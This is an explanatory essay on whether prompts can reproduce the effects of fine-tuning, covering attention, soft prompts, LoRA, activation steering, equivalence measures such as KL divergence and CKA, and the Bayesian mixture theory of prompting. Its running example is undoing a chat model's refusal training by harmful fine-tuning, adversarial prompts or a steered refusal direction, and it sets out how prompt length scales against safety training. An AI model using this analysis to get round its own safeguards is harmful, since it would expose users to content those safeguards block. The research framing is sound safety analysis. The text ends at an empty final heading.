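# Can prompting emulate fine-tuning? Matching a model's outputs and matching its internal states

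## What prompting and fine-tuning change in a language model

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it, one piece at a time. People usually change its behaviour by changing either the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it answers, or the weights, which are the billions of stored numbers that determine how it computes. They usually change the weights by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the behaviour they want. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, treat prompting and fine-tuning as the two primary ways to get new information into a model, and try to make fine-tuning reproduce the effect of a prompt. The reverse problem is to make a prompt reproduce the effect of fine-tuning.

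Suppose a company trains a chat model to refuse harmful requests. One person fine-tunes a copy on examples in which the assistant complies, and the copy then answers requests that the original refuses. Another person leaves the weights unchanged and finds a prompt that makes the original comply. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) cite earlier findings that minimal fine-tuning can undo safety training and that adversarial text can get around it.

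The *target model* is the fine-tuned copy that the prompt is meant to imitate. The prompted original may give answers that are hard to tell apart from the target model's. It may be doing the same computation internally, or it may only be producing similar answers. A company that tests one model and draws conclusions about the other needs to know which is the case.

### From text to the next word

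Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the design in pseudocode. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are common words or fragments such as "ing" and "pre", and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a vector (a list of numbers) stored in a table. Many designs add a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence.

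The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a new vector for every token position. Each of these vectors is an *internal state*, or activation. The vector at a given position starts as a description of the token alone, and by the upper layers it also carries information about the preceding text.

Each layer has two steps, and each step adds its result to the incoming state instead of replacing it. The attention step brings in information from other positions. Then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately.

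In attention, the model multiplies the current token's state by a weight matrix to get a *query* vector q. It multiplies the state of every token so far, the current one included, by two other matrices to get a *key* k and a *value* v for each. The inner product of the query with a token's key is a score for how much that token matters to the current one. A function named *softmax* then turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

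α_t = exp(q·k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q·k_u / √d)

Here d is the length of the query vector and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The result is the average of the value vectors weighted by these shares, Σ_t α_t v_t. Three tokens with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the attention. If one more token with a score of 3 is added in front, it gets 64%, and the others drop to 24%, 9% and 3%. The tokens in a prompt shift attention in the same way, though real models run many of these attention heads in parallel at each layer.

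In a chat model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the states at the prompt's positions do not depend on what the user types after it. The feed-forward network processes each position separately, so a prompt can affect the states of later tokens only through attention, apart from shifting their positions in the sequence.

After the last layer, an output matrix turns the state at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The *weights*, written θ, are all of the model's matrices, from the embedding table to the output matrix. They stay the same for any input text.

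### Hard prompts, soft prompts and prefixes

A *hard prompt* is a sequence of ordinary tokens placed before the content. Commercial chat products start with one, the system prompt, in which the operator sets a persona, an output format or safety rules. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) points out that the transformer architecture does not separate the system prompt, the user's input and the model's reply, but processes them as one sequence.

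Searching for a good hard prompt is difficult because tokens come from a finite list, so a word can't be adjusted slightly to improve it. A *soft prompt* avoids this problem by replacing the embeddings of prompt tokens with vectors that can take any values. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) trained these vectors by gradient descent (many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error) while keeping all the model's weights frozen. For their largest model, with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors had 20,480 trainable numbers.

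*Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) places freely trainable vectors, called a *prefix*, before the content in every layer, not just at the input. The model takes the states at these positions from a trained table instead of computing them. All later positions attend to these states as if they had come from real text.

A soft prompt can do anything that a hard prompt can, and a prefix can do anything that a soft prompt can, as Petrov and colleagues show. If the embeddings of a hard prompt's tokens are used as a soft prompt, the model computes exactly what it did before. Similarly, if the states that a soft prompt produces at its positions in every layer are used as a prefix, the rest of the computation stays the same. Neither conversion generally works in reverse, because an arbitrary vector is usually not the embedding of any token, and an arbitrary set of vectors in layer 10 is usually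 not something that the lower layers could produce from any input.

A prompt made of free vectors can produce more distinct outputs than a hard prompt of the same length. With V tokens in the vocabulary, a one-token hard prompt has V possible settings, so it can select at most V of the V^V mappings from a one-token question to a one-token answer. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which a single free vector can select any of these mappings. They chose its weights by hand, so it proves what the architecture permits, not what a trained model does. On LLaMA-7B, a trained model, they tried each of the 32,000 tokens as a prompt and got 24,426 distinct completions. A non-exhaustive search over a single free vector gave at least 46,812 distinct ten-token sequences.

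Soft prompts and prefixes leave the model's own weights unchanged, so for the question of emulation they belong with prompts. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (Li, Su and Collier, 2025) instead classifies soft prompts as "parameter-efficient fine-tuning", alongside methods that do alter weights, because all of them involve training something. For emulation, soft prompts and prefixes are mainly useful as an upper bound, since typed text cannot do anything that a prefix cannot.

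### Fine-tuning, LoRA and steering

Full fine-tuning starts from the original weights and can change any of them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where Φ₀ is the original weights and ΔΦ is an update of the same size, about 175 billion numbers for GPT-3. At each step, the training program takes an example, checks how probable the model makes the desired reply, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that reply more probable. In the running example, the copy's desired replies are the compliant ones.

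Hu and colleagues propose low-rank adaptation, or *LoRA*, which trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning. It freezes each original matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, where r, the rank, is small. Hu and colleagues report that a rank of one or two can suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank is 12,288. A square matrix of that size has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank two have 49,152 in total. After training, one can add BA to W₀ and discard B and A. Because this leaves an ordinary model with different weights, LoRA is fine-tuning in the full sense, unlike a prefix.

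Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and so change which tokens attend to which. A prompt leaves those matrices unchanged, and Petrov and colleagues prove that, within an attention layer, even a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the content tokens.

*Activation steering* leaves both the text and the weights alone and intervenes while the model runs. The operator picks a layer and adds a fixed vector to the states there. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write the steered state at position i as

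r̃_i = F(r̃_{<i}, s_i; θ) + λv

where F is the model's ordinary computation from the earlier states and the current token s_i, v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. The earlier states in the formula already include the steering, so its effect carries along the text. The vector itself tends to come from prompts. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) runs the model on a pair of contrasting prompts, one about love and one about hate, say, and takes the difference between the two states. It is now common to average over many prompts on each side. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others in which a single direction of this sort was enough to switch refusal on or off, so steering gives a third way of making the original chat model comply.

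*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the added vector as a learned bias. Adding λv to the bias term at the end of that layer's feed-forward network would indeed produce the same states at every position. So steering is closer to fine-tuning than to prompting, even though it changes no weights.

### The question written out

Let f(θ, x) stand for what a model with weights θ does with the text x. The original model has weights θ and the target model has weights θ′. The question is whether there is a prompt p such that

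f(θ, p ⊕ x) ≈ f(θ′, x) for every x in some range of interest,

where p ⊕ x means p followed by x. The formula leaves open what f returns. If f returns next-token probabilities, a match is *output equivalence*. If it returns the internal states at the positions of x, a match is *representational equivalence*. The sign ≈ hides a further choice, namely how close is close enough.

The same prompt p must be used for every input x. If p could vary with x, someone could paste the target's answer into p with an instruction to repeat it, which would match the target's outputs without emulating it. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single hard prompt for a whole task. Even if no single prompt can emulate the target, the model may still be unsafe, because an attacker who wants one harmful answer needs only a prompt that works once.

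Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, claims that prompting can emulate fine-tuning in general. According to the theorem, for any tolerance ε, an original model with enough of the fine-tuning examples in its prompt comes within ε of the fine-tuned model in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two give to any set of outputs). The theorem makes the strong assumptions of unlimited context, unlimited computation, and access to the fine-tuning data. The proof also has a doubtful step, which assumes that the original model is Turing complete (able to carry out any computation) whatever its weights. Yu and colleagues describe the corresponding result for prompts as applying to a suitably constructed transformer, and a given chat model is not guaranteed to be one.

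Yu and colleagues find limits to prompting. They ask whether a model's error on a list of question-and-answer pairs can be brought below a set threshold by some hard prompt whose length is polynomial in the length of the answers. Deciding this is NP-complete even for a single pair, so no known method is fast in every case. They also prove that, for some lists of questions, no transformer can produce every possible list of answers through prompts of this length.

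Hard prompts cannot emulate every fine-tune, but neither result settles whether a hard prompt can emulate the copy that complies. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and the proof constructs its hard cases by encoding logic puzzles in a transformer. The other theorem is about arbitrary lists of answers, and a fine-tuned copy's answers are not arbitrary.

*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) describes prompting as a search for behaviour within the set that a fixed model can reach, and fine-tuning as a change to that set. For any particular target behaviour, it therefore matters whether the behaviour was already in the original model's set.

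### Undoing a safety fine-tune, imitating a harmful one

In the running example, the original model probably already has the abilities that the prompt needs. It learned most of what it knows before anyone trained it to refuse, and its weights still hold those abilities after that training. To undo a safety fine-tune, a prompt only has to bring them back out. Petrov and colleagues argue that prompts are good at eliciting skills from the first round of training and can also combine them. The finding that one direction controls refusal also suggests that the change needed is small for someone who can edit internal states, but there may be no prompt that produces the same change.

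Imitating a harmful fine-tune is a different problem if the fine-tuning added something, such as technical facts about a dangerous subject that the original model never saw, because the prompt then has to supply them. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves an upper limit on how much new information a transformer can take from a prompt, however long the prompt is. Petrov and colleagues add that no prompt can teach a task that needs new attention patterns. Within those limits, an attacker could paste in the missing facts, but would need to have them already. Many harmful fine-tunes will both add information and change the model's willingness or tone. One that changes only willingness or tone is much closer to the case of undoing a fine-tune.

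Which of these methods a person can use depends on their access to the model. Someone with text-only access, through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface, can only send hard prompts. A fine-tuning service also lets customers upload examples, which the provider uses to train a private copy that it runs on its own machines. A customer could make the compliant copy in the running example this way, if the provider's checks let the examples through, but normally could not steer it or give it a prefix, because the weights and internal states stay with the provider. Someone with open weights, which the developer has published for download, can use all of these methods, as can the developer of a closed model.

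Published demonstrations of steering require access to a model's activations, but most users can only exchange text with the model. Mishra and colleagues therefore warn against treating a successful steering attack as evidence that a user of a closed model could produce the same behaviour with a prompt.

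## Output equivalence: when a prompted model answers as a fine-tuned one does

The weakest form of output equivalence is an equal success rate. Suppose the fine-tuned copy of the chat model complies with 50 of 100 harmful requests, and the original with some prompt in front also complies with 50. Both have an attack success rate (the share of harmful requests a model complies with under an attack) of 50%. But they may both comply with only 25 of the same requests, both refuse another 25, and disagree on the remaining 50. In that case, using the prompted original to predict which requests the fine-tuned copy answers would be no better than guessing.

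In *On the Transformations across Reward Model, Parameter Update, and In-Context Prompt*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) count a prompt and a weight update as equivalent only if one reproduces the effect of the other, so similar average performance is not enough.

A stricter grade of equivalence requires both models to give the same answers on a stated list of inputs. This is easy to check if each model always outputs its most probable token, but chat products usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities. Suppose the fine-tuned model refuses a request with probability 0.51 and the prompted model refuses it with probability 0.99. Refusal is the most probable answer for both, so they pass the check. Over 100 random draws, though, the fine-tuned model complies about 49 times and the prompted model about once.

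Comparing the probabilities themselves avoids this problem. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*,

D(P‖Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities that two models give to the answer y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the result is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the target complies with probability 0.9 and the prompted original with probability 0.8, the divergence is about 0.037 nats. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, turns such a number into a limit on behaviour: the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). At 0.02 nats, no type of answer can differ in probability by more than 10 percentage points.

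Two models with a small average divergence can still differ noticeably. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 5 nats over a 500-token answer, and one such answer is usually enough to tell the models apart. Averaging over inputs can also hide a rare failure. If the average over 1,000 inputs is 0.01 nats, the models could still differ by 10 nats on one of them, and that input may be the one that matters for safety.

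The strictest grade of output equivalence requires the prompted model and the fine-tuned model to give the same output on every possible input, including gibberish. No amount of testing can establish this, so it mostly serves as the ideal that the other grades approximate.

### One prompt for all inputs, or a new prompt for each

A universal prompt, one that stays the same for all inputs, can't list the target's answers when there are many inputs, because 500 tokens can't hold 10,000 answers. Writing a prompt for each input also takes more compute, and *RLPE* (2026) describes methods that avoid this by training a model to write one prompt for a whole task.

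A middle case is to optimise a prompt on a short list of tasks and then score it on the same list. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *GEPA*, using a program that searches for better prompts. The tasks involved writing code for a type of AMD chip, and the score was the share of the chip's vector capacity that the code used. GPT-4o, with up to ten attempts at correcting its code, averaged 4.25%. When the search could keep a separate best solution for each task, the average rose to 30.52%. A single prompt from the search, used on all the tasks, averaged 26.85%. So most of the gain came from advice that applied across the tasks, but the search had already seen them, so the result is weak evidence of how the prompt would perform on new ones.

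Agrawal and colleagues also tested a universal prompt that makes a model worse. They reversed the reward and evolved a single instruction on problems from the 2022–2024 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. On the 30 problems of 2025, the instruction cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%. It contained irrelevant trivia, and its main effect was to make the model end most replies with a blank template instead of an answer. A model made bad at mathematics by fine-tuning could also score 10%, but for unrelated reasons.

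### Searching for a prompt that mimics a weight update

Cai and colleagues write the emulation question as an exact equation between output probabilities. Let π₀ be the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and π\* the target's. The aim is a prompt p such that

π₀(y | p ⊕ x) = π\*(y | x) for all x and y.

Since exact equality is out of reach in practice, they give two approximations. One is to choose the p that minimises D(π₀‖π\*), averaged over a set of inputs. The other is to imitate the target by sampling its answers and choosing the p that makes them most probable under the prompted original. Scoring imitation by log-probability, as is usual, minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, D(π\*‖π₀).

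The direction of the divergence matters when a prompt captures only part of the target's behaviour. Suppose the target complies with a request half the time and the prompted original always complies. D(π₀‖π\*) is then log 2, or 0.69 nats, because the target often complies too. D(π\*‖π₀) is infinite, because the target sometimes refuses and the prompted original never does. The missing refusals may not matter when looking for the worst that a model might do, but they should matter to anyone who wants a faithful stand-in for the target.

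Either search is hard over ordinary text, so Cai and colleagues suggest optimising a soft prompt instead, or proposing candidate texts and scoring them one at a time. If the fine-tuning data are available, one can also paste all of them into the prompt, though the result may not be equivalent. The opposite conversion, from a prompt to a weight update, is much easier because weights can be adjusted gradually, and Cai and colleagues list many uses for it. In 2024, they knew of no direct application for converting weights to a prompt.

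Many programs optimise prompts for task reward rather than similarity to a target model. *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gives the common objective of recent methods as J(p) = E[R], the expected reward on a task under the prompt p. These programs can find a prompt that scores as well as a fine-tuned model, but this is evidence only for the weakest grade of equivalence. A failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists. *p1* (2026) reports that the success of prompt optimisation depends on how the reward signal varies, so the failure may come from the signal rather than the model.

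### The prompt as evidence

There is a theoretical argument that a suitable prompt often does exist, and it treats prompting as Bayesian inference. Its main premise is that the model is a mixture of behaviours. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model has read anything. One can picture a text by an unknown author who belongs to one of two groups, with α as the share of bad authors.

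The next premise is that a prompt acts as evidence about which component is at work. If the mixture formula holds for whole texts, this follows from Bayes' rule. After the prompt s,

odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt that P₋ would produce far more often than P₊ shifts the odds towards P₋, so the model's next words become more like P₋'s. A prompt can make a rare component dominant this way, but it can't add one that is absent, because if α is zero, the odds of P₋ are zero for every prompt.

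Suppose the component's prior odds are one in a million, and each token of the prompt carries 0.2 nats of evidence on average, multiplying the odds by e^0.2, or about 1.22. Reaching even odds takes ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats, which is about 69 tokens, or some fifty words. At 92 tokens the odds are about 99 to 1. If further safety training makes the component a thousand times rarer, the prompt has to be only about 35 tokens longer to reach the same odds.

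Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They give every sentence a behaviour score from −1 to +1 and assume that P₋ averages at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. They also assume that P₋ and P₊ stay at least β nats apart per sentence, however much of P₋'s text they have read. Then for any ε there is a prompt of

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. The proof builds the prompt by sampling text from P₋. It covers only the next sentence, so a long harmful answer would need a version with larger units of text.

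Other text in the model's context counts as evidence too. A safety system prompt favours P₊, and Wolf and colleagues prove that an attacker can outweigh it by adding text roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. The model's earlier refusals in a conversation favour P₊ in the same way. If the operator draws n replies and keeps the best-behaved one, this adds only a log n term inside the formula's bracket.

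The argument has a gap when applied to emulation. Suppose that P₋ is exactly the target model. The prompted original then converges on P₋ after the same prompt, but the mimicry objective compares it with the target without any prompt. The prompted and unprompted targets are equal only if the target answers x the same way with or without the prompt before it. This may be roughly true for a target that always complies. It is less likely for a target whose answers depend on details of the context, since 69 tokens of bad behaviour themselves change the context.

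### Testing the mixture premise

The mixture formula by itself implies very little, because there are endless ways to split any probability distribution into two parts. Claiming that a *particular* target is a component with weight α is more substantive, since this is true exactly when the original gives every text at least α times the probability that the target gives it.

Softmax never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so for texts up to any fixed length, some positive α exists for every target. But α may shrink as the texts get longer. Suppose the original keeps predicting the target's text worse than the target does, by 0.2 nats per token, however much of that text it is given. For texts of n tokens, α can then be at most e^(−0.2n), and a longer prompt never provides enough evidence to offset the smaller α. A target is "absent" in this setting if such a gap never closes, so the premise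 holds only if the original, given more of the target's text, comes to predict that text about as well as the target does.

Wolf and colleagues measured such a gap with the 2023 model Llama 2 13B chat. They used LoRA to train a copy to produce statements low in agreeableness. They then sampled text from the copy, fed it to both models, and recorded the KL divergence between their predictions. The divergence fell roughly linearly over the first three sentences, which gave an estimate of log(1/α)/β = 3 sentences. The original model also began to behave badly after a similar length of text, and its default safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

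Across their experiments, estimates of log(1/α) range from 18 to 30, or prior weights between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. β ranges from 5 to 20 nats per sentence, or 0.2 to 0.8 nats per token assuming 25 tokens per sentence. The worked example above used the low end of that range.

When Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the base model, which had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the training on people's ratings that makes a base model into a well-behaved assistant), β was surprisingly only a fifth as large. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. To take invented numbers, a component at one in a thousand with a β of 4 needs 1.7 sentences to reach even odds, while one at one in a billion with a β of 20 needs only about one.

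These results support the premise for a narrow case. The experiments covered two behaviours in short opinion statements, the divergence curves average ten sampled texts, and the targets were light fine-tunes of the model under test. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a natural way to extract a model's true components, which is why they use fine-tuned copies as stand-ins. They also use the chat model in two incompatible roles. To estimate β, it stands for P₊, which should stay far from P₋ forever, but to show convergence, it stands for the whole mixture, which should end up at P₋. The experiments support the mixture as a reasonable approximation for attitudes and tone, but they didn't test it for a fine-tune that adds knowledge or skill.

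### Where the mixture is known

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of unknown components by training small networks on coin flips. Each training sequence had 100 flips of one coin, with a bias drawn uniformly at random. An ideal predictor for this data follows Laplace's rule, which gives heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. The trained networks come close to this predictor, so their components are known.

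According to the theory of Genewein and colleagues, a long enough hard prompt can always make such a predictor optimal for a new target if the target is a single task to which training gave some weight. One example is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, for which a prompt of 1,000 flips with 200 heads moves the Laplace estimate of the probability of heads to 0.2006. They also tried all 64 hard prompts of six flips. None was optimal, as expected, since the closest estimates to 0.2 that six flips can give are 0.25, with one head, and 0.125, with none. A soft prompt of six vectors did reach the optimum.

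The next target was a mixture of two coins, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, each equally likely. No prompt matched this target. Flips typical of the 0.2 coin move the predictor towards 0.2, flips typical of the 0.8 coin move it towards 0.8, and a balanced set moves it towards 0.5. No sequence of flips leaves it with exactly two possible biases. After ten heads in a row, the target predicts heads at 80%, while the unprompted predictor is at 11/12, or 92%. Soft prompts of six vectors improved the predictions but did not reach the optimum, and neither did soft prompts of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning succeeded, and so did LoRA on the transformer.

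So prompting can fail to produce a behaviour even if training covered each of its parts. A chat model fine-tuned to play one of two characters, depending on the user's first words, has this structure. But the limit depends on what the mixture contains, so it may not apply to language models. Genewein and colleagues construct a predictor that can be prompted into any mixture of coins, because some of its components read the prompt as a program. They call the construction artificial and unrelated to how developers train frontier models. Even so, a plain English instruction to pick one of two characters is a little like a program, and a model that follows instructions well may treat it as one.

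The other limit Genewein and colleagues prove concerns substantially new tasks, meaning those that require behaviour unlike that of any component. This formalises the case of the absent component and agrees with the finding of Petrov and colleagues that prompts elicit existing skills. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what counts as new for a frontier model, because nobody knows its training distribution explicitly. They also consider an idealised universal predictor that gives some weight to every computable distribution. For any computable target, some prompt can bring this predictor close to it, but the prompt may have to be very long, and longer still for greater accuracy. Whether short prompts would be enough is an open problem.

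They also found that a soft prompt made an untrained transformer, with random weights, perform close to optimally on coin flips, at least for sequences no longer than those used to tune the prompt. Because that network had learned no mixture of behaviours, a soft prompt that reproduces a target does not show that the original model already contained the target's behaviour, or that any typed text could bring it out.

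### Prompting against fine-tuning on ordinary tasks

Prompting has its best record against fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, mostly on the weakest grade. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), an early and influential case, introduced URIAL. This method gives a base model, which continues text but has no training as an assistant, a fixed prompt with instructions and three example exchanges. Cai and colleagues summarise the result as matching or even beating models trained with fine-tuning and RLHF. They add that the aim was never to mimic a particular weight update.

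Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions on which a strong language model grades the answers. URIAL scored below instruction fine-tuning, especially with more capable base models. Adding more high-quality examples, some of them chosen by a search, narrowed the gap. When there was little training data, prompting was a viable alternative to fine-tuning. The decoding parameters, which control how tokens are selected from the model's probabilities, also played a crucial role, so an equal score can depend on a setting that is part of neither the prompt nor the weights.

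Agrawal and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, then shows a language model the current prompt, the transcripts and any feedback such as error messages, and asks for a better prompt. If the new prompt scores higher on those tasks, GEPA adds it to a pool. It draws the next prompt to improve from those that are best on at least one task, which keeps the search from getting stuck on a single idea. The rival method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Both started from the same model, Qwen3 8B, and these are the test scores in per cent:

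| Task | Before | GRPO (weights) | GEPA (prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
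| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 |

GEPA used 3,936 trial runs on average and GRPO used 24,000. The GRPO runs trained LoRA corrections, and full fine-tuning gave a similar picture.

These results show that a prompt can raise scores more than a round of training, but not that it imitates the training. On HotpotQA the prompted system does far better, so if each answer is scored as right or wrong, the two systems differ on at least 19% of the questions. A prompt that emulated the GRPO model would also have to reproduce its failures. On LiveBench-Math the scores are nearly equal, but the share of questions that both systems answer correctly could be anywhere from 3% to 51%.

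The prompts also seem to contain information about the task and little that is specific to one model. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model from another company. Its average score rose by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts optimised on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) reports results on a hard version of HoVer that suggest prompts and weight updates are not interchangeable. Optimising the prompt once with GEPA and then training the weights gave 18.7% accuracy, no better than training the weights alone, and a larger budget for the prompt search did not help. Re-optimising the prompt throughout weight training raised accuracy to 22.9%. In a further test, the weights from that joint training scored 21.2% with their own prompt and 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the base model.

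## Representational equivalence: when the internal states match as well

Suppose a prompt p makes the original chat model answer just as the compliant copy does, and we want to compare their internal states. For an input x, the original receives p ⊕ x and the copy receives only x, so the original has states at the prompt's positions with no counterpart in the copy. A sensible comparison leaves those states out and pairs the two models' states at each token of x, in the same layer. With a 50-token prompt, the original's state at position 51 is paired with the copy's state at position 1, and so on.

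The pairing can fail in two ways. First, the prompt shifts the content 50 positions later. In a model that adds a position vector to each embedding, this shift changes the states even if the prompt has no other effect. Numbering the target's positions from 51 removes that difference. Second, the models may choose different words when they answer, so their states belong to different texts. To prevent this, the experimenter has to feed both models the same text, including the answer, and record the states as each model reads it.

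### Grades of representational equivalence

The strictest grade is *identical states*, where the two models compute the same vector at every content token in every layer. Real models will at best come close, and the distance between two states is hard to interpret without knowing how much the states vary from text to text.

A looser grade allows the models' states to differ by an *invertible linear map*. A single invertible matrix A must satisfy h = Ah′ for every input, where h is a state of the prompted original and h′ is the paired state of the target. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) explains why one might allow this. If a layer multiplies its incoming states by a weight matrix, transforming the states by A and the weights by the inverse of A leaves the layer's output the same. Nothing makes separately trained networks use the same coordinates,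 so it makes sense to ignore A when comparing them. This makes less sense for a fine-tuned copy, which starts with the original's coordinates. Any later layer that fine-tuning didn't change has the same weights in both models, so transforming its incoming states would change its output.

States can also pass this test by accident. Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure whose score is unchanged by any invertible linear map can't distinguish representations once the states have at least as many dimensions as there are examples. With 1,000 texts and states of 4,096 numbers, some matrix will usually map one model's states exactly onto the other's, even if the two are unrelated. Linear regression between the two sets of states, which *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses to measure representations, has the same problem unless the fit is checked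 on new texts.

Kornblith and colleagues propose comparing the *geometry* of the states instead, with a measure named *centred kernel alignment*, or CKA. Let the rows of X be the prompted original's states for n examples at one layer, and the rows of Y the target's. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then hold the inner products between every pair of examples, in one model and in the other. With H = I − 11ᵀ/n, a matrix that subtracts averages, the formula is

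CKA(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices, which runs from 0 to 1. For three examples, the states form a triangle in each model, and CKA is 1 if the triangles have the same shape, whatever their size and whichever way they point. Rotations, reflections and overall scaling leave CKA unchanged, but other linear maps generally don't. Kornblith and colleagues found that it could match up corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, where earlier measures failed.

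CKA can be high even when the states differ in an important way, because the directions with the most variance dominate the score. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) traces this to the squaring in the formula. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and fine-tuning replaces the content of the low-variance direction with something unrelated. CKA falls only from 1 to 0.9999. If a single low-variance direction controls refusal, CKA could stay near 1 even when fine-tuning changes the model from refusing to complying.

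CKA is also too high when there are few examples. For two unrelated sets of 100 random states, one set per model and 4,096 numbers per state, CKA is about 0.98. This is because random vectors in so many dimensions are all nearly perpendicular, so both sets have nearly the same geometry. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias.

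CKA can also be too low. If two models have the same 1,000 perpendicular states of equal length, moving a single state very far out in one model lowers CKA from 1 to about 0.03, although the other 999 states still agree. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that stretching the distances between states can also lower CKA, even if every state keeps the same nearest neighbours. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) reports that different versions of the CKA formula give different results on the same data.

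Another grade of equivalence requires the two models to share *feature directions*. A feature direction is a vector v whose inner product with the state tracks some property, such as whether the model is about to refuse. The models share it if v tracks the same property in both. An invertible map between their states doesn't guarantee this. If h = Ah′, where h′ is the target's state, then v·h = (Aᵀv)·h′, so the property is still readable in the target, but along Aᵀv instead of v. For example, a 90-degree rotation would leave CKA at 1 but make v track something else.

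The last grade is having the same *causal mechanism*. To establish this, one has to change a state in the same way in both models and see whether the outputs change in the same way. Observing the states isn't enough, even if they are identical on every tested text, because an intervention can create states that none of those texts produced.

A related test, *stitching*, feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites a finding that stitching succeeds even between networks trained to rely on different visual cues, and also calls a high similarity score misleading in that case. Later layers can often use states that were produced in a different way.

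### Equal outputs from different states

Two networks with the same outputs can have different internal states. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden state from W₁x to QW₁x. The hidden states can vary even more if some of the input is irrelevant to the task. In one example, the network had learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues chose weights that arranged the items' hidden states in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs optimal.

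Some of these solutions are less arbitrary than others. If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data determine the hidden states except for rotation and reflection. Braun and colleagues show that requiring robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these task-specific states, but requiring robustness to input noise or low error on new data does not. They found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks.

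Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually doesn't move them very far, which is a reason to expect a fine-tuned chat model's internal states to resemble the original's. Equal outputs alone would not be a reason to expect this.

### The exception at the last layer

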